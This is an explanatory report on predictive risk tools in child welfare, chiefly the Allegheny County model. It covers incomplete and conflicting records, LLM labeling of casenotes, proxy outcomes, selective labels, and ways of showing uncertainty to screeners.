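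A completeness warning shows the official what is missing without changing the score. For our family, it could show that the parents' work is unknown and that the score would be 16 percent with a steady job and 44 percent without one. This is more useful than a general notice that the file is 90 percent complete, because the missing 10 percent may or may not affect the score.

None of these methods helps the family that paid for private treatment, because the missing record doesn't appear as a blank in its file. The county would first have to record whom each source covers. If it knew that a mother had been on Medicaid all year, the lack of a treatment record would be good evidence that she had no treatment, but it would be almost no evidence if she had private insurance. Version 2 has a crude feature of this kind, which indicates whether the county had created an ID number for a person before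 the referral. It helps separate people who are new to the county's systems from people who are already in them but have, say, no jail record.

### When two sources disagree

Suppose a neighbor tells the county that a mother's violent ex-partner has moved back in, while a relative says he hasn't. Among otherwise similar families, 30 percent have a child removed if such a man lives in the home and 10 percent if he doesn't. If the two sources are equally reliable and there is no other evidence, the chance that he lives there is one half and the family's risk is 20 percent. But many databases store such a fact in a single field and keep only the latest entry. A prediction tool that uses such a database will show 30 percent if the neighbor called last and 10 percent if the relative did, and the screener won't see that the reports conflict.

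The even split is a special case. Let r₁ be the chance that the neighbor is right about such things and r₂ the chance that the relative is. If the two report independently, then

$$\frac{P(\text{he lives there})}{P(\text{he does not})}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}\times\frac{1-r_2}{r_2}$$

where the prior odds are what the county would have believed without either report. Equally reliable sources cancel out, which leaves the prior odds. If a violent ex-partner lives in only one of ten such homes, the family's risk is 12 percent, not 20. If the prior odds are even but the neighbor is right 90 percent of the time and the relative 70 percent, the chance that he lives there is 79 percent and the family's risk is 26 percent.

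Agencies rarely know how reliable their sources are, so they couldn't do this calculation precisely. But it shows that they would need to keep both statements, record who made each one, and know whether the sources are independent. If a teacher, a nurse and a caseworker all heard about the ex-partner from the same neighbor, the county has only one independent report.

Keeping only the latest entry makes sense for facts that change. If the two reports are six months apart, both may be true, because people move out. Dates would help distinguish a change from a contradiction.

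Some tools keep both sides of certain disagreements. For the other children named in a referral, version 2 of the Allegheny tool counts both the referrals and the founded allegations from the past 90 days. If a caller alleged abuse and an investigator found none, the model can take both into account. But a count of zero founded allegations may also mean that nobody investigated, so here too missing information can look the same as a negative finding.

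Even trained observers contradict each other about what they have seen. Moon and colleagues cite a case, described by the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, in which one police officer recorded that a house was in fair condition and had food in it, while another recorded that it was dirty and had no food. A single case doesn't show how common such contradictions are.

### How often forms and casenotes disagree

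*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to measuring the uncertainty that missing and contradictory records add. It compares two records that the same caseworker made about the same family, for 2,000 cases from Washington State. One record was the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form that more than 30 states have adopted, which rates each risk factor from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). The other was the caseworker's casenotes, which researchers in an earlier project had turned into ratings.

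Saxena and colleagues counted only stark mismatches, in which the caseworker either described at least a moderate risk in the notes but marked "no risk" on the form, or explicitly described no risk in the notes but marked at least a moderate risk on the form. The table shows six of the 11 factors they compared.

| Risk factor | Risk in the notes, none on the form | No risk in the notes, moderate or high on the form |
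|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home environment | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | not given |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Caregiver doesn't recognize the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect himself or herself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The first column gives a share of the cases whose notes mention that risk, and the second gives a share of the cases whose notes don't. In almost a third of the cases where a caseworker described an unsafe home, the form listed "no risk" for the home. A model trained only on the forms would treat those homes as safe.

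Saxena and colleagues warn that these figures are not error rates for the form. A caseworker may conclude that somebody sexually abused a child and mark the risk as high on the form, but write in the notes that there is no ongoing danger because the mother has protected the child since. Both entries are correct. The caseworker may also have written them at different times. The researchers argue that predictions based on such incomplete assessments must be highly uncertain. That seems likely, but they didn't test whether adding the notes would improve a prediction.

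Moon and colleagues tested this with the 277 families in their study, who had all been through a program that tries to reunite children with their parents. They trained 14 models to predict whether a family would be reunited, using the two risk assessments, the casenotes or both. For the casenotes, they used a *topic model*, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and measures how much of each family's casenotes belongs to each group.

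More than 80 percent of the families were reunited, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of the models. The best model based on assessments alone was 86 percent accurate but identified only 17 percent of the families who were not reunited. The best model based on casenotes alone was less accurate, at 70 percent, but identified 36 percent of those families. Combining the casenotes with the assessments removed that advantage.

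This is weak evidence that notes are better than forms. The percentages are one of six families in the test data for the assessments and five of 14 for the notes. The casenote model predicted no reunion for 21 of 84 families, and picking 21 at random would have found three or four of the 14. A better reason to doubt the assessments is that they were poor predictors of how a case would end, even though they included scores from just before it closed. Moon and colleagues suggest that parents and caseworkers may both have given favorable ratings because they wanted the family reunited.

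### Does text settle contradictions or add new ones?

Text can explain a contradiction, as in the case of the mother who protected her child, but it can also contain contradictions. In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) studied 12,391 casenotes about 462 families at a Midwestern agency. They excluded the notes that investigators write at the start of a case, partly because these sometimes contained contradictory facts. Instead, they used notes by caseworkers who saw the families regularly, and fitted a topic model with 19 topics, such as substance misuse, housing costs and parenting classes. For families with more than 40 contacts, they divided the notes into ten equal parts and tracked each topic over time.

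The topics rose and fell throughout. A parent might be gaining skills in a class while losing an apartment, so a score calculated in March could differ from one calculated in June without either being a mistake. However, as Saxena and colleagues point out, the curves measure how much caseworkers wrote about a topic, not how much danger there was. A caseworker may mention once that a child is being bullied at school, and the problem may be over by the next visit.

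Saxena and colleagues also found that some caseworkers described a child's mood on the way to a visit, while others recorded only the transport arrangements. A program that searched these notes for signs of distress would find more of them in the files of caseworkers who write more. In one case, a mother told her caseworker about a rodent infestation. The caseworker called the landlord to help, but then carried out a home safety assessment, which put the infestation permanently on the mother's record, so a mother who hadn't mentioned the problem would have had a cleaner file. Saxena and colleagues add that a parent's refusal of a service may be recorded elsewhere as a poor rating for cooperation with the agency, so a gap in one record can count against the parent in another.

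Some omissions are deliberate. Moon and colleagues found that during criminal investigations, caseworkers wrote that they had left out details because of privacy laws. These are presumably among the more serious cases, so the notes may be least complete in the cases where a prediction matters most.

Unlike topic models, which only count words, language models can interpret sentences. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested one at a large Canadian child welfare agency. They chose the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 because it was small enough to run on local computers, without sending private files to an outside company. For each of 6,031 casenotes from 100 cases, the model judged whether the family was making progress on a goal in its service plan, such as a father learning to control his anger. One of the researchers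 labeled all the notes by hand and asked agency staff about the unclear ones.

For cases that lasted up to 145 days, the model's labels matched the researcher's on 80 percent of the notes. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60. In cases of 233 to 387 days, agreement fell to 73 percent and kappa to 0.40. For the longest cases, kappa was 0.47. Most of the decline came from notes that the model wrongly labeled as showing progress. In the 233-to-387-day group, it did this for 47 percent of the notes in which the researcher found no progress.

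A newer model would probably avoid some of these errors. If a goal mentioned a safety plan, Llama tended to count any note about safety as progress. It also failed to interpret hospital abbreviations and mental health terms that a caseworker would know. But the researchers had replaced names with a general label to protect the families, so the model often failed to identify which parent a note was about. A better model could identify the parent only when the context allowed it.

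In other notes, it was unclear whether the family had made progress. One plan called for separated parents to work with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. The agency's staff could see reasons both for and against counting this as progress. Plans also went out of date as new problems arose. For example, if a parent is under house arrest, a goal about visits with the child no longer describes what the family needs.

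The study didn't test whether a language model can find contradictions between notes, and it couldn't have, because the model read only one note at a time. The model also had to summarize each note before answering, and a summary can leave out important details. A more useful test for our purposes would give a model the whole file and ask it to list conflicting statements, with the date and source of each, so that an official could check the original notes.

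Researchers are already using language models' labels as data. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a paper about inequality in how algorithms distribute scarce help, used Moon and colleagues' method to label child welfare casenotes. Any note the model mislabels becomes an error in the data for the next analysis.

Using language models to write case records adds another risk. Moon and colleagues cite research in which caseworkers for homeless people saw value in tools that summarize casenotes. If a summary includes the neighbor's report about the ex-partner but omits the relative's denial, it has the same effect as a database that keeps only one entry. If the summary is then added to the file, a later reader might mistake it for a second source confirming the neighbor's report.

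### What agencies say about their own data

Few agencies use predictive risk models, partly because they worry about data quality. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Erin Dalton, director of Allegheny's Department of Human Services, says states fear their data are too poor to produce good results. In her experience, sharing data between agencies matters more than data quality. Linking more sources fills some gaps, but only for the people those sources cover. For example, adding records from another public program would not show treatment that a family paid for privately.

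Alex Adams of ACF told StateScoop that the federal government's data on state child welfare systems are about two years out of date. This lag is a bigger problem for national policy than for a county tool that reads the county's own database at the time of the call.

A county's own records can also be out of date. In surveys during the Allegheny tool's first months, screeners worried that it couldn't detect outdated information. Nearly three quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they frequently did. When a score was high, more than 60 percent rarely or never searched the records further, often because they had already done so or because the score was based on the same records. This is reasonable, because searching the same records again wouldn't reveal missing information.

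The county has since let workers report scores that look wrong. This should help with errors that screeners can notice, such as an old problem that a family has already solved. It will help less when a score is too low because a record is missing, because that score looks like any other low score.

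## When the outcome itself is uncertain

Even with a complete file on every family, a model can learn only if somebody knows what happened to past families. The teams that predicted Dutch births could look up past births in a register. But child maltreatment mostly happens in private, and it enters a record only if somebody notices and reports it, the agency investigates, and the investigator finds enough evidence.

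In 2019, US agencies substantiated at least one maltreatment report for about 656,000 children. *Implementation of SEEK in a Children’s Advocacy Center*, a paper on screening families for risk factors, calls this figure "undoubtedly an underestimate". An unsubstantiated report doesn't prove that nothing happened. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a study of predicting abuse from medical bills, cites research in which unsubstantiated reports strongly predicted later substantiated reports and fatal injuries.

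Agencies therefore train their models on a *proxy outcome*, a recorded event that stands in for the one they care about. Deaths are recorded fairly reliably but are too rare to train a model on. According to the *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* on the North Carolina legislature's website, developers typically choose outcomes that "occur often enough to be measured reliably", such as repeat reports or foster care. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, tried four outcomes for the Colorado county. Two were removal from home within one year and within two years if the county investigates, and the other two were a new report within the same periods if it doesn't. They chose removal within two years.

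The Allegheny developers also chose to predict removal, and dropped repeat reports partly because of custody disputes. Another reason, Vaithianathan and colleagues explain, was that racial disproportion is greatest at the reporting stage, so a model of future reports tends to overrepresent Black children. The repeat-report scores also added nothing to the removal scores when the developers compared both with hospital injuries.

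Removing a child from home requires a judge's order, so an angry neighbor can't cause a removal with a phone call alone. Removal is still an imperfect measure of harm.

### When the record and the harm come apart

Suppose a father beats his son and nobody outside the family finds out. Another boy, whom nobody has harmed, enters foster care because his only parent is in the hospital for months. In the training data, only the second boy is counted as having the outcome.

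Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, describe such errors with a simple formula. Let p* be a family's risk of the real harm and p its risk of the recorded proxy. Let β be the share of harmed families in which the proxy doesn't occur, and α the share of unharmed families in which it does. Then:

$$p=(1-\beta)\,p^*+\alpha\,(1-p^*)$$

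If judges remove a child from 60 percent of harmed families and 5 percent of the others, β is 0.4 and α is 0.05. A family with a 28 percent risk of harm then has a 20 percent risk of removal, and a family with a 4 percent risk of harm has a 7 percent risk of removal. The sevenfold difference in risk of harm becomes a less than threefold difference in risk of removal, but the families are still in the right order. A county that knew α and β could also calculate p* from p.

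This requires α and β to be the same for all families. If they aren't, a tool can look more accurate than it is. Suppose a child will be seriously harmed in 100 of 1,000 families, and a tool flags 70 percent of these families and clears 80 percent of the rest. The table compares the tool's real accuracy with what a county would measure if it could see only removals. In the middle column, judges remove children at the rates above, whether or not the tool flagged the family. In the last column, a long official history makes both a flag and a removal more likely. If the tool flagged the family, judges remove a child from 80 percent of the harmed families and 20 percent of the unharmed ones. If it didn't, they remove a child from only 20 percent of the harmed families and 2.5 percent of the unharmed ones.

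| | Real harm | Removal, errors unrelated to the flag | Removal, errors related to the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families with the outcome, flagged | 70 | 51 | 92 |
| Families with the outcome, cleared | 30 | 54 | 24 |
| Precision | 28% | 20% | 37% |
| Recall | 70% | 49% | 79% |
| AUC | 75% | 63% | 81% |

The tool is the same in every column, but the county would measure an AUC of 63 or 81 percent. It couldn't tell from the removals alone whether the true figure was higher or lower.

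Adding features to a model trained to predict arrests can make it worse at predicting crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person probably committed fewer offenses, because offenses there are more likely to lead to arrest. If neighborhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested. Adding neighborhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime.

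Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the errors in the proxy are systematic. With purely random errors, more features generally help. An agency can't easily check which kind of error its proxy has, because it doesn't observe the true outcome. Even with real data on 25,918 felony arrests, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who went on to commit crimes. In child welfare, contact with public clinics might work like the policed neighborhood, because staff there see families often and must report their suspicions.

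### Outcomes that only some families can have

A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty. The Allegheny model has the same difficulty because its developers used only referrals that the county had investigated.

Suppose a county receives 1,000 calls about families with identical records. Screeners investigate the 600 that sound most worrying, and 180 of these, or 30 percent, lead to a removal. If the county had investigated the other 400, 40 of those would have led to a removal. The right estimate for a new call about such a family is therefore 22 percent (220 of the 1,000), but a model trained on the investigated calls will predict 30 percent. The model will also look calibrated, because the test data contain only investigated calls.

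The county cannot correct for this by comparing investigated and dismissed calls with the same recorded facts, because the screeners also relied on what they heard from the caller. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such unrecorded influences leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a way around this called *contraction*, which uses the fact that some decision-makers are stricter than others. Suppose one hotline screener investigates 60 of every 100 calls, and 15 lead to a removal. Another investigates 40, and 10 lead to a removal. The county takes the first screener's 60 calls and drops the 20 that the model scores lowest. It knows the outcomes of the remaining 40. If 13 of them led to a removal, the model did better than the second screener with the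 same number of investigations.

The comparison is fair only if both screeners receive similar calls. It also can't test the model on calls that even the first screener would dismiss. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that many standard corrections have the same weakness. They assume every kind of case has some chance of being selected, but the cases people find easy to dismiss never enter the data.

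A follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), trains a model on experts' decisions where they consistently agree and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. In simulations of selective labels, this method beat the alternatives in every setup except its known failure case. The danger is that experts may agree because they all make the same mistake.

Researchers can also report a range. In a *sensitivity analysis*, they vary an assumption they can't check and see how much the result changes. In our example, the county knows about 180 removals and nothing about the 400 dismissed calls, so without any assumption the overall rate could be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. If the county assumes that the dismissed calls were at least a third as risky as the others but no riskier, the range narrows to between 22 and 30 percent.

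Newer work hasn't eliminated the need for such assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only ranges when the decision-maker knew more than the records contain. To get a single answer, it assumes that the recorded facts account for the selection and that every kind of case had a chance of going either way. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) welcomes more rigorous methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues and describes the underlying problem as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

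### When help makes a correct warning look wrong

A child welfare prediction is supposed to change what happens, whereas predicting a birth in a research competition has no effect on whether the child is born. Suppose a tool flags 100 families, and a child would be seriously harmed in 40 of them if nobody stepped in. The county visits all 100, arranges drug treatment and child care, and prevents the harm in 20 of those 40 families. The records then show harm in only 20 families, so 80 of the flags look like false alarms, although only 60 were.

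If the county retrains its model on these results, the estimated risk for similar families will fall by half, and they may no longer get a visit. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that ordinary training systematically underestimates the risk of high-risk people who would benefit most from help.

When the proxy is a child's removal from home, investigating a family because of a prediction can also make the prediction more likely to come true. Investigators may find a reason for removal that no caller had mentioned and that they would have missed without a visit.

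Someone using a score also has to know whether it describes the risk before or after the county intervenes. According to Guerdan and colleagues, the Allegheny developers wanted to measure the risk before intervention. But a model trained on investigated referrals estimates the chance of removal *if the county investigates*. Suppose a family has no heating in January and a caseworker could fix this in a day. The risk of removal after an investigation is low, so the family may get a low score, even though the children are in danger if nobody comes.

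An intervention may also make the proxy more or less reliable. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan and colleagues reanalyzed data on a medical program whose algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. Among patients without high need, 37 percent of those outside the program had high costs anyway, compared with 64 percent of those in it, probably because closer supervision leads to more bills. Among patients with high need, 39 percent of those outside the program did not have high costs, compared with 13 percent of those in it. A family under supervision might similarly be more likely to have a child removed at a given level of danger because more people are watching.

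Guerdan and colleagues developed a method that corrects for both the faulty proxy and the effect of the intervention. In their experiments, correcting for only one gave unreliable results. The method still needs good estimates of α and β, and it assumes that no unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the outcome, which is implausible for hotline decisions.

### Does the Allegheny tool predict harm or the county's own decisions?

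In *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union audited the Allegheny tool using the county's data and objected that the tool predicts future agency actions. The audit also describes a feedback loop in which the tool influences who loses a child, and those removals are then used to judge its accuracy. The loop is weaker than it could be because Allegheny's investigators never see the score, but the score still affects which families they visit.

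There is good evidence that removals depend on more than danger to the child. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, cite a Michigan study of calls about children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children. Two of the three authors helped develop the Allegheny tool, so this isn't a point that only its critics make. (They also cite research suggesting that differences in actual risk are the main reason for racial disparities overall.)

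In their report on version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues accept as valid the concern that the model may predict the system's response rather than the underlying risk. They reply that the scores also track injuries recorded by a hospital, which has no say in foster placements. For *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020), Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues linked the records of 47,305 children referred to the county between April 2010 and May 2016 with records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. They compared the children in the top 5 percent of risk with those in the bottom half.

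| Children with an emergency or inpatient visit, per 100 | Top 5 percent | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from any cause | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The researchers also checked hospital visits for cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause. If high-scoring children simply went to the hospital more often, they should have had more of these visits too. The study found no association between scores and cancer visits.

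A tenfold difference in abuse injuries is hard to explain if the scores reflect only the county's habits. But that difference is between the two ends of the scale, and even in the top group, 98 of 100 children had no recorded abuse injury. The developers' version 2 report compares referrals that meet the high-risk rule with all others, which is closer to how the county uses the tool. For referrals that met the rule, the odds of a later abuse injury were 1.46 times as high, and the odds of any injury were 1.73 times as high.

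The results of the cancer check were also less reassuring in that report. For non-Black children, high-risk referrals had 1.68 times the odds of a later cancer visit (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly more than the 1.60 for abuse injuries in the same group. The cancer result could be due to chance, since the developers ran several such comparisons and found no clear association for all children together. It could also mean that high-scoring non-Black children use this hospital more for reasons unrelated to maltreatment. For Black children, the cancer check raised no concern, but the association with abuse injuries was weaker, at 1.23.

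Moon and colleagues object that the agency would probably intervene once it considered a family high-risk, which could distort the relationship between scores and injuries. Help that prevents injuries would make the scores look less accurate, while caseworkers who send children to the doctor would make the scores look more accurate. Hospital records also depend on human judgment. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies suggesting that doctors are more likely to report possible abuse if the child is Black, and to miss it if the child is white. Such bias is less of a problem when counting injuries from any cause, but that count includes ordinary accidents.

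The critics are right that removal partly measures the agency's own decisions, and the developers are right that the scores reflect more than those decisions. The hospital data can't show how much of a given score is due to the agency's decisions. The data support using the scores to rank referrals more than they support reading a score as a child's chance of being abused. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that false positives and false negatives both fell after the county introduced the tool, but their finding has the same limit because they used later removals to define the errors.

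### What better data could fix

Testing a model against more outcomes would help when the proxy is poor. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on one proxy and test it on several others, such as substantiated allegations, repeat reports and hospital stays. Good results on all of these are reassuring, but less so if the same agency produced all the data. In the data behind the Douglas County tool, which cover eleven Colorado counties, about 27 percent of children with a later severe, near-fatal or fatal incident had earlier scored in the top tenth, and only 5.8 percent in the bottom quarter. However, the incidents came from child welfare files. Vaithianathan and colleagues also used each child's highest earlier score, so a child with many reports had more chances to land in the top tenth.

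An agency could instead train its model on an outcome recorded outside the agency. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model that used Medicaid bills to predict whether doctors would record abuse or neglect. It flagged 98.5 percent of the recorded cases but correctly cleared only 9.5 percent of the other children, and its AUC was 62 percent. The published figures imply that about 73 percent of the test cases had recorded abuse or neglect, so flagging every child would have been almost as accurate as using the model. The model performed poorly, but it used only bills, and a county could try predicting the same outcome from its own, richer records.

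Abuse that nobody noticed won't appear in any linked database. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the more general point that we can't tell from observational data alone whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Some of the uncertainty is about definitions rather than facts. Saxena and colleagues note that public agencies define their outcomes poorly and inconsistently. If two caseworkers disagree about whether a filthy kitchen amounts to neglect, a better record of the kitchen won't resolve their disagreement.

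Selective labels are easier to fix, at least in principle. Agencies could investigate a random sample of dismissed calls, as suggested earlier, though this would mean sending investigators to families nobody was very worried about. Old records are a partial substitute. When the Douglas County developers scored past calls, they found that screeners had dismissed over 40 percent of the children with the top score, and that 27 percent of those children were reported again and placed in care within two years. This doesn't show what an immediate investigation would have found, because some families' situations got worse after the first call and others never came to the county's attention again. Allegheny also calculates scores for the reports that state law requires it to investigate. Testing the model on these reports would avoid the screeners' selection, although they involve more serious allegations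 than the calls screeners use the score for.

No amount of data can show what would have happened to a particular family if the county had made the opposite decision. If a county chose at random which borderline calls to investigate, it could learn the average effect of an investigation on similar families. It could hardly do this with the most alarming calls, because choosing at random would leave some children without protection.

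## Telling decision-makers how uncertain a prediction is

An agency can't remove most of this uncertainty, but it can decide how much of it officials see. A display might show how likely the event is, how uncertain that estimate is, how complete the family's file is, and how accurate the tool has been in the past.

Four things are easy to mix up: the predicted risk, how much it would change under another reasonable model, how much information is missing from the file, and how often the tool's flags are wrong. A 20 percent risk may be based on data from 10,000 similar families or from 50, and the family's file may be full or contain nothing about the father. Officials also need the four for different purposes. A high chance that a child will be removed from home is a reason to investigate, while a gap in the file may be a reason to phone the school. If another reasonable model would have given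 a much lower risk, or if the tool's flags are usually wrong, the screener should give the score less weight.

Tools in use mostly show how likely an event is. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reproduces a screen on which three children score 16, 15 and 17. The 17 stands out at the top, and a plot below it shows how often children with each score enter foster care within two years. The screen doesn't show a range around the 17 or list missing records.

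### Six ways to show the same family

Suppose the county with 10,000 similar past families gets a call about a new one. It doesn't know whether a grandparent lives nearby or whether a parent has a steady job. If these gaps are accidental, the family's risk is 20 percent, the rate for all 10,000. A screener might see this result in any of six forms:

| Format | What the screener sees | What it tells | What it hides |
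|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 17 out of 20 | The family ranks above about 80 percent of others | The chance of removal |
| Risk band | Medium risk (10 to 30 percent) | Roughly how likely removal is | Whether the risk is 11 or 29 percent |
| Frequency | Of 100 families with similar records, 20 had a child removed within two years | The chance, and that it describes a group | What "similar" means, and how many families the county counted |
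| Range | 20 percent (19 to 21 percent) | How precisely the county knows the group's rate | What another model would have estimated |
| Set of outcomes | No removal (90 percent coverage) | Which outcomes the tool treats as plausible | That 20 in 100 such families do have a removal |
| Missing facts | Unknown: grandparent, parents' work. 4 percent with both, 44 percent with neither | Which facts would change the estimate | Gaps that nobody has noticed |

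The score is the easiest to misread, because 17 out of 20 looks like an 85 percent chance. When researchers studied the tool in Douglas County, Colorado, the top score of 20 meant only a 35 percent chance of removal.

The frequency avoids this mistake, but like the other formats, it reflects only the county's records. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that officials can safely act on a calibrated probability alone only if they have no relevant information that the model lacks. A screener also has information from the call. If the teacher described bruises, 20 percent is the starting point for a judgment about this family, and the display should make clear that the figure doesn't account for the allegation.

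Sets of outcomes come from *conformal prediction*, a method that turns any model's probabilities into a list of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90 percent. The county first looks at past families and calculates how surprising each outcome was, as 1 minus the probability the model had given it. It then finds the cutoff λ that at least 90 percent of these surprises don't exceed. For a new family with features x, the set contains every outcome y that would be no more surprising than that:

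$$C(x)=\{\,y : 1-\hat p_y(x)\le\lambda\,\}$$

If the county knew both facts about all 10,000 past families, it would assign a risk of 4 percent to a quarter of them, 16 percent to half and 44 percent to the remaining quarter. The cutoff would then be 0.56, the surprise when a family with a 44 percent risk has a child removed. Families at 44 percent would get a set with both outcomes, which always includes the actual outcome but gives the screener almost no information. All the others would get "no removal."

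The sets contain the true outcome for 91 percent of the 10,000 families, as guaranteed. But coverage is 100 percent for families with a prediction of 44 percent and only 84 percent for those with a prediction of 16 percent. For our new family, whose file has gaps that the past files didn't, the figure is 80 percent. Hullman and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average over many cases, and note that some applied papers wrongly describe such sets as "personalized". A set also doesn't show which of its outcomes is more likely. Sets make more sense when there are many possible outcomes, such as diagnoses, than when there are two.

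### Why a precise average looks like a predictable person

The range in the table, 19 to 21 percent, is a 95 percent confidence interval. With n past families and an event rate of p, it is approximately

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With data on 100 past families, the range would be 12 to 28 percent. Data on a million would make it too narrow to notice, but would not make the new family's future any easier to predict.

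In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested whether people confuse a precise average with a predictable outcome. They asked 2,351 lay volunteers online to imagine a contest in which whoever slides a boulder farther across the ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars." Volunteers could rent a special boulder that slides 104 meters on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Single slides vary so much that the special boulder wins only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the standard one. That increase is worth about 17 Ice Dollars.

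Some volunteers saw a chart with a range for each boulder's average slide, estimated from 1,000 slides per boulder. The range was about 103 to 105 meters for the special boulder and 99 to 101 for the other, so the special boulder seemed certain to win. Other volunteers saw the range of individual slides, about 74 to 134 meters for the special boulder and 70 to 130 for the other. Those who saw the narrow ranges offered more for the special boulder and overestimated their chance of winning with it. In a second experiment, an animation of single slides also led to better estimates than the narrow ranges did.

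Experts make the same mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered, randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Everyone saw the same findings, but the charts showed either how precisely the average was estimated, how widely individual outcomes varied, or both. Experts who saw only the precision of the average significantly overestimated how well treatments worked. Those who saw both judged the findings more accurately.

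Neither team tested risk scores, but a screener who sees "20 percent (19 to 21 percent)" could easily take it for an exact measurement of this family. The range also understates the uncertainty, because it accounts only for chance variation in which past families were in the county's data. In the ovarian cancer study, which used large training samples, this sampling uncertainty mattered far less than the choice of model and data. Barreñada and colleagues note that researchers can readily calculate and plot sampling uncertainty, while other kinds mostly stay invisible.

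If a county shows a range, it should show the spread of outcomes beside that range. For a yes-or-no event, the county could use a picture of 100 small houses with 20 shaded.

### Do people decide better when they see uncertainty?

Showing probabilities seems to help a little. *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty* surveyed medical students, doctors and people outside medicine about clinical and non-clinical choices in written scenarios. Those who saw explicit probabilities made choices with an expected loss of $1,017, compared with $1,066 for the rest. People outside medicine benefited about twice as much as the medical participants.

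Evidence on showing people an estimate's uncertainty is more mixed. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested ranges on 16 hospital professionals, of whom 12 planned shifts as ward managers or their assistants and four were nurses. The study used a prototype that forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. In one version, a shaded band around each forecast showed its 95 percent range.

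Participants were very good at finding the days that needed a change of plan, with an average F1 of at least 0.94 in every version. They were much worse at finding the days with the least or most certain forecasts, with F1 scores between 0.28 and 0.50. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading a note that explained the band. The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, although they didn't perform significantly worse.

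One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when the absence forecast was uncertain. A hotline screener may not have that option. Rollwagen and colleagues note that people in earlier studies understood similar ranges without help, so the chart or the setting may partly explain why these participants had trouble. The study had only 16 participants, so its results are a reason for caution about this design but don't settle whether ranges work in general.

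Many other experiments use a *confidence score*, the model's estimate of the chance that its own answer is right. For a yes-or-no event this restates the risk, since a 20 percent chance of removal means 80 percent confidence in "no removal." A confidence score is useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that this difference can matter more than how often the model is right. In its experiment, people chose among four colors with the help of one of five AI assistants. Four assistants were right 66 percent of the time. The fifth was right 55 percent of the time, but its confidence was almost always higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones.

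The fifth assistant might be more useful than one that is right 66 percent of the time. Suppose a person working alone gets half the questions right. Always following the 66 percent assistant would raise that to 66 percent. If the person instead followed the fifth assistant only when it was confident, they would get those 55 percent of the questions right, plus about half of the other 45 percent, for a total of roughly 77 percent. Child welfare tools can't match this, because nobody can tell in advance which 20 of 100 similar families will have a child removed.

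People notice confidence scores. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 participants rated their own confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. Explaining the uncertainty to them changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

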